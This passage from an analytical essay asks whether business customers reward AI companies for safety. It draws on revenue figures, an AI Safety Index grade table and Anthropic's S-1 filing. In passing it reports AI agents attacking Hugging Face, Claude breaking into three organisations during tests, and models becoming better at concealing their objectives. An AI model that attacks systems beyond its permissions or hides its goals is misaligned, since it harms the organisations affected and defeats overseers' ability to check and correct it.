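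Kelly attributes that month's attention to safety to the incidents and to whistleblowers' claims about AI's dangers. Amodei credits employees with more influence than customers. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers or the media.

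This is a modest claim about customers from the best-known advocate of the view that they reward safety. The claim about recruits is also hard to check, since Amodei gives no examples in the passage. thezvi worries that some candidates may mention a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

Competition for customers can also speed up releases. A week after Amodei called for a slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. Buyers' demand for better models explains this timing at least as well as their demand for care explains any decision in the table. The model must have been nearly finished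 when the report appeared, so the rivalry can have affected only its release date.

### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's revenue appears to have grown after it disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though it might have suffered if customers punished carelessness. The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. The increase would be about 75% in less than seven weeks, but the two reports may not have measured quite the same thing.

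Even if both numbers are right, they do not show that customers were indifferent. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two reports, and revenue from a popular new model can make up for the loss of many customers. If customers worth 5% of the August run rate had left in disgust, OpenAI would have lost $2 billion a year, and nobody outside the company could have known that its run rate would otherwise have been $72 billion instead of $70 billion.

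Customers who were worried also had few alternatives. Anthropic disclosed within days that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, so moving from OpenAI to its main rival would not have avoided the problem. Others were still under contract or needed months to move. Some may reasonably have decided that the incident was weak evidence about the product they used, because it was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI did not sell. OpenAI's pauses may have reassured others.

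The reported growth suggests any penalty was small compared with the reward for a better model. A manager at OpenAI who looked only at sales would have had little reason to slow down.

### Anthropic's slower quarter

If many customers had left OpenAI over safety, Anthropic would have been an obvious alternative, but its growth slowed sharply. The former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Growth of 4% a month still compounds to about 60% a year.

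The Irish Times offers competition and a summer lull as explanations, though it notes that seasonal dips usually affect mature businesses. thezvi points to Fable's data retention problems and the strength of OpenAI's models. If he is right about data retention, Anthropic lost some business that quarter because of a measure against severe risks. None of these explanations involves customers punishing Anthropic for its own incidents.

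Price seems to have mattered as well. Vercel runs a platform that developers use to send requests to different AI models. TechCentral.ie reports that open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of the platform's text in August, up from 13% in April. Once a model has been downloaded, its maker cannot watch for misuse or withdraw it. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. A bank would probably choose differently from these developers.

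Refusing one customer can also put off others. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

### Do firms with more business customers get better safety marks?

If business customers made AI firms safer, firms that depended more on those customers should get better safety grades from independent experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The table lists the companies from highest grade to lowest.

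| Company | Overall grade | Main source of money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Sales to businesses |
| OpenAI | C+ | Consumer subscriptions, with growing business sales |
| Google DeepMind | C | Google's advertising |
| xAI | D | Investors, and advertising and subscriptions on X |
| Z.ai | D | Installing models for organisations |
| Meta | D | Advertising |
| DeepSeek | D | Its founder's hedge fund |
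| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Cloud services for businesses |

Across all eight companies, selling mainly to organisations did not go with a higher rank. The three that did ranked first, fifth and eighth, an average of about 4.7, and three companies picked at random would average 4.5. The order of the top three does fit the argument, because Anthropic depended most on businesses and ranked first, and OpenAI came second. But three companies can be ordered in only six ways, so chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

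Eight companies are too few to prove anything, and they differ in too many other respects. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they had customers. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba work under Chinese law and may publish less information that graders can use. Marks for published policies may also reflect governments' demands. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these voluntary practices into law. Dubach thinks shared regulatory pressure could explain why rivals' frameworks resemble Anthropic's.

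The most relevant grades for severe risks are those for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. No company got better than a D. Anthropic still got one of the bottom grades despite its dependence on businesses, but the grades predate all the decisions of 2026.

A better test would be to compare one company's safety marks before and after its customers changed. OpenAI is a candidate because it now gets more than half its revenue from businesses, by Sacra's estimate. But the Hugging Face incident and new laws might explain any improvement.

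### What Anthropic told investors about safety and competition

Anthropic's S-1 describes safety work partly as a risk to its business. According to TechCentral.ie, the company warns that safety measures may slow its models' progress relative to rivals that accept fewer limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, these measures may also affect revenue growth. Anthropic's directors must weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, and the company warns that this could reduce the value of its shares.

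Companies have a legal incentive to list every way they might lose money, so these warnings do not show that safety loses Anthropic money overall. Boston 25 News notes that the company also stresses its care to attract business customers. Some safety measures could bring in revenue while others lose money, if customers pay for dependable answers and secure data but not for a delay in training.

Anthropic expects that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". If all the leading models become good enough for most work, buyers could start to choose suppliers based on how careful they are. They could also choose the cheapest, as many companies in the 2025 a16z survey were already inclined to do.

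Anthropic has a commercial reason to worry about severe risks that does not depend on its customers' preferences. It warns in the filing that a serious incident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which could hurt Anthropic even if its own models were not at fault. Anthropic therefore benefits when its rivals are careful but, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, no company can count on the others' precautions unless a rule binds them all. This is consistent with thezvi's reading of the S-1, that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The six-week delay was a small exception.

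The filing gives more commercial importance to speed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company says it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. CBS News reported that the company also admits this approach could produce new models too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Nolan adds that the company may also become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives.
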